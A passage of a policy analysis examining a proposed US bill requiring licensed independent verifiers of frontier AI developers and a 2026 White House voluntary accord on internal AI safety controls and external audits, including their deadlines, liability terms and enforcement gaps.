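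The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization. To get a license, the verifier would submit its proposed tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If a later discovery invalidated a favorable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days.

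The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding or check that a developer had made a correction. These assessments would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and could expose findings that a company had marked as resolved without fixing the problem, as BP's refineries did. The Under Secretary could also examine a disputed redaction. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, even if it had to choose from a licensed list.

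Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that it licenses organizations to judge whether a framework is adequate, instead of writing into law detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date.

But the bill's test of adequacy is very loose. Safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, that would amount to $13 billion a year. A verifier who expected the model to add $50 billion a year to the economy could approve it. Another might reject it, either because they wouldn't offset a possible million deaths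 against higher productivity or because they put the chance at 1 in 100, and the bill doesn't specify who would be right.

A verifier could lose its license if a model it had assessed turned out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would discourage lenient reviews, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every fix they could think of, and developers might then not know which fixes were urgent.

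Licensed verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill would therefore protect even careless verifiers, while Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow good practice. The threat of losing a license would have to be the main incentive for verifiers to be careful.

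The bill could also prevent the Illinois audit from ever starting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party auditing, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" could still lead to a dispute over whether the prohibition covers these laws, because all three states have already passed them.

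If federal rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois law, the state's emergency management agency must designate them as rules developers can follow instead of the state's. The White House accord couldn't qualify while it remained voluntary.

The bill doesn't seem close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only its introduction and referral to two House committees. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of that month, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

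### The White House accord

The administration's alternative is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI). The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls were working, and have a board committee consider internal and external auditors' reports (text quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law later might make sense.

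Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that missed a deadline would risk bad publicity and perhaps the administration's displeasure. Amazon and Microsoft haven't signed the accord.

Stan lists the dates the companies agreed on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

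The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due. In that time they can learn about the company and request documents, but they will have few agreed criteria until the standards exist. Whether controls are "working" is a question about operating effectiveness. If an auditor wanted six months of records from controls that began on January 31, they could not reach a sound conclusion before August.

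The board committees may therefore hold their first meetings without any findings from the external auditor. They could still approve the audit's scope and decide that the auditor will report to them instead of to management. A director could also ask whether the standards cover models that staff use internally, since a company could write standards only for the products it sells.

The published deadlines leave most of the audit terms to the companies, with no required auditor qualifications, no minimum access to staff or records, and no date for a public report. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own, so six auditors could report that controls were working at six companies with very different controls. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to spend two weeks reading policies, or by commissioning something close to the AAL-2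 audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and would probably gain business if the accord required accredited auditors. But neither the accord's deadlines nor the Illinois law provides for anyone to inspect the auditors' work.

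The contracts the six companies sign this month could fill some of these gaps. Most will probably need an Illinois audit a year later, so they have a reason to agree now on interviews, note-taking and what the auditor may publish. If they adopt the weakest terms that satisfy the accord, the same auditors may have to renegotiate them in 2028.
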